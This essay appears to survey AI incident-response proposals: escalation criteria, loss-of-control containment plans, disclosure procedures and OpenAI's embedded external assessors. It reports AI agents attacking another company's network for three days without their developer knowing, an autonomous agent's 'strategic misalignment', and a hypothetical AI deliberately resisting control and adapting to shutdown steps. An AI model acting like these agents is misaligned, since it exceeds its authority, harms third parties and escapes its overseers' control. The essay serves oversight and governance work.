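Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately, even if nobody has yet been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its model. They borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox. They argue that waiting for harm is a mistake when there is little time to intervene, the harm would probably be severe and irreversible, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. For example, a developer might know that its model had been stolen but not what the thief was doing with it.

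California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if harm follows. But under OpenAI's own reporting framework, an incident can qualify for disclosure without causing harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored hacking campaign, which had a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI. They were harder to apply to sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. No single image would count as an international emergency, so the framework groups incidents that share a cause.

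Grouped cases still required judgement. Even together, the deepfakes scored no higher than level 3 out of 5 in any category of harm, below the level 4 cut-off for severe harm, but Gomez and colleagues still classed the case as one to escalate. They classed a case of "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent as warranting only an alert, so a developer "losing control" must mean something more serious than an agent misbehaving. It is unclear whether the agents that filled the German wiki would meet that threshold. The case for escalating the Hugging Face breach is much stronger, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company for three days without OpenAI knowing.

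Some harms have no clear start or end date. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. People would learn to ignore an alarm that this number always triggered, but without any alarm a serious problem could grow unnoticed. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track their normal losses from fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance, so that the trigger is an unusual change in the rate. The same approach could suit the pace of AI research, where an emergency would also have no single start date.

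### Who decides, and how quickly

A trigger is of little use unless someone has the authority to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) plans for catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, argues that AI labs, cloud providers and regulators should agree on a disclosure procedure. In July, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of the regular assessments it runs across several companies.

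| Proposal | Who decides | Who is told | How fast | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation criteria | Whoever applies the eight tests | Other countries | Immediately for three kinds of event | The tests do not cover this |
| Loss-of-control plan | Automatic switches for accidents; authorised officials for a hostile AI system | Those who must shut down networks, computers or power | Automatically, or in steps | The plan is about containment, not publication |
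| Agreed disclosure procedure | A coordinating authority, not yet chosen | Labs, cloud providers and regulators | No deadline proposed | Evidence, which outsiders could see on agreed terms |
| METR's regular assessments | The company, which chooses to take part | The company first, then the public | At intervals, not tied to releases | Non-public information the company does not approve for release |

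Gruetzemacher's plan is the fastest because some of it requires no decision at the time. If many AI systems get into a destructive loop by accident, a "circuit breaker" would cut the connection automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly. If a system is deliberately resisting control, officials would escalate in stages because it may adapt to each step. Their measures would range from closer monitoring and isolating the system to shutting down the power supply and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction.

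The warning rule helps explain this difference. A circuit breaker that resets in minutes has a low C, so a small probability of danger can justify using it. If shutting down a power grid would do 30 units of harm and prevent 100, officials would need to be at least 30% sure of the danger, even ignoring K and M. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food, medicine and backup power supplies so that a shutdown would do less harm. If these preparations reduced the harm to 10 units, the threshold would fall to 10%.

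Gruetzemacher does not cover how to detect a loss of control or verify that it is real, but suggests that the response should still work when detection and verification are poor. A shutdown switch might meet that standard, but the official deciding whether to use it would still need to know whether the risk was closer to 3% or 30%, and a mistaken shutdown of a power grid could kill people. Switches that automatically trigger small, reversible steps are much easier to defend.

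Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, focuses more on coordination between organisations. He points out that a framework OpenAI writes for itself does not bind the other organisations involved in an incident. His procedure would include a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence and set terms for independent access to it. He cites as a precedent an exercise in which Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers responded to a simulated earthquake. The two sides also developed a joint procedure for using social media in a disaster.

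This is encouraging, but emergency workers on both sides of a border want to rescue the same people, while AI labs compete with one another and a regulator that receives evidence may later use it in court. Simon does not say who the coordinating authority should be, which would probably be the hardest thing for the parties to agree on.

Simon's earlier research also shows the danger of withholding too much information. After three Israeli teenagers were kidnapped, the military imposed a gag order, and people shared rumours on WhatsApp. Simon found that officials corrected none of the rumours during the operation. People were more likely to believe unverified claims that seemed to come from an authority. An AI company that has to withhold details during an emergency could still correct false claims about who is affected.

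METR's regular assessments deal with slower dangers. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which confidential facts could appear in the public report. Because the assessments are repeated on a schedule, a company cannot avoid scrutiny by delaying a release. But the schedule does not help when a company has half an hour to decide whether to stop a test.

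### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

In November 2026, OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task:

- Apollo is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside the company for four months.
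- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can choose what to investigate. The two organisations were still negotiating a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for misalignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site.
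- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Much of this access is valuable. For example, Apollo can see training data, intermediate versions of models and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. But OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.) METR said in October that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

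The limits on conversations may matter more in an emergency, because staff often know about a problem before it appears in a report. Sydney Von Arx founded Nightingale, the group that uncovered the German wiki incident. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

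The assessors can publish some information against OpenAI's wishes, but not all of it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions but not always the evidence behind them. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that refusal. thezvi writes that Transluce cannot publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because these are often its most advanced.

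*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles the company announced in September. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, which is why software researchers wait for a patch. It is harder to justify for a finding that would not help attackers, such as evidence that staff ignored an alert. And if an assessor discovered that OpenAI's agents were inside another company's network, that company would need to know the same day.

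Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's pledge. The researchers may be angry about losing their jobs, but they know how OpenAI deals with outside investigators because they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation.

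### How prepared companies and governments are

Surveys provide more evidence about the readiness of governments than of companies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents and joint exercises between countries. Some governments may have confidential plans that the assessment missed, but those plans would not help a company that doesn't know which office to contact.

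Most of the evidence about companies comes from their own statements. Five developers described their safeguards to the Future of Life Institute in 2025, but their answers do not show how they would perform in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to set up ways of managing security flaws and other risks, and that five more signed an updated version in July 2025. These promises are useful, but they do not require companies to show that their plans work.

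The Hugging Face breach is a better test because OpenAI had to respond to a real event. After the alert on 19 July, the company took more than five hours to begin stopping its tests. OpenAI has since introduced stricter rules, but thezvi notes that none of the four new assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

An unannounced drill could provide some of that evidence. An outside assessor could plant a realistic alert and measure how long staff took to stop the test, identify who was affected and call them. The company could publish those three response times without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
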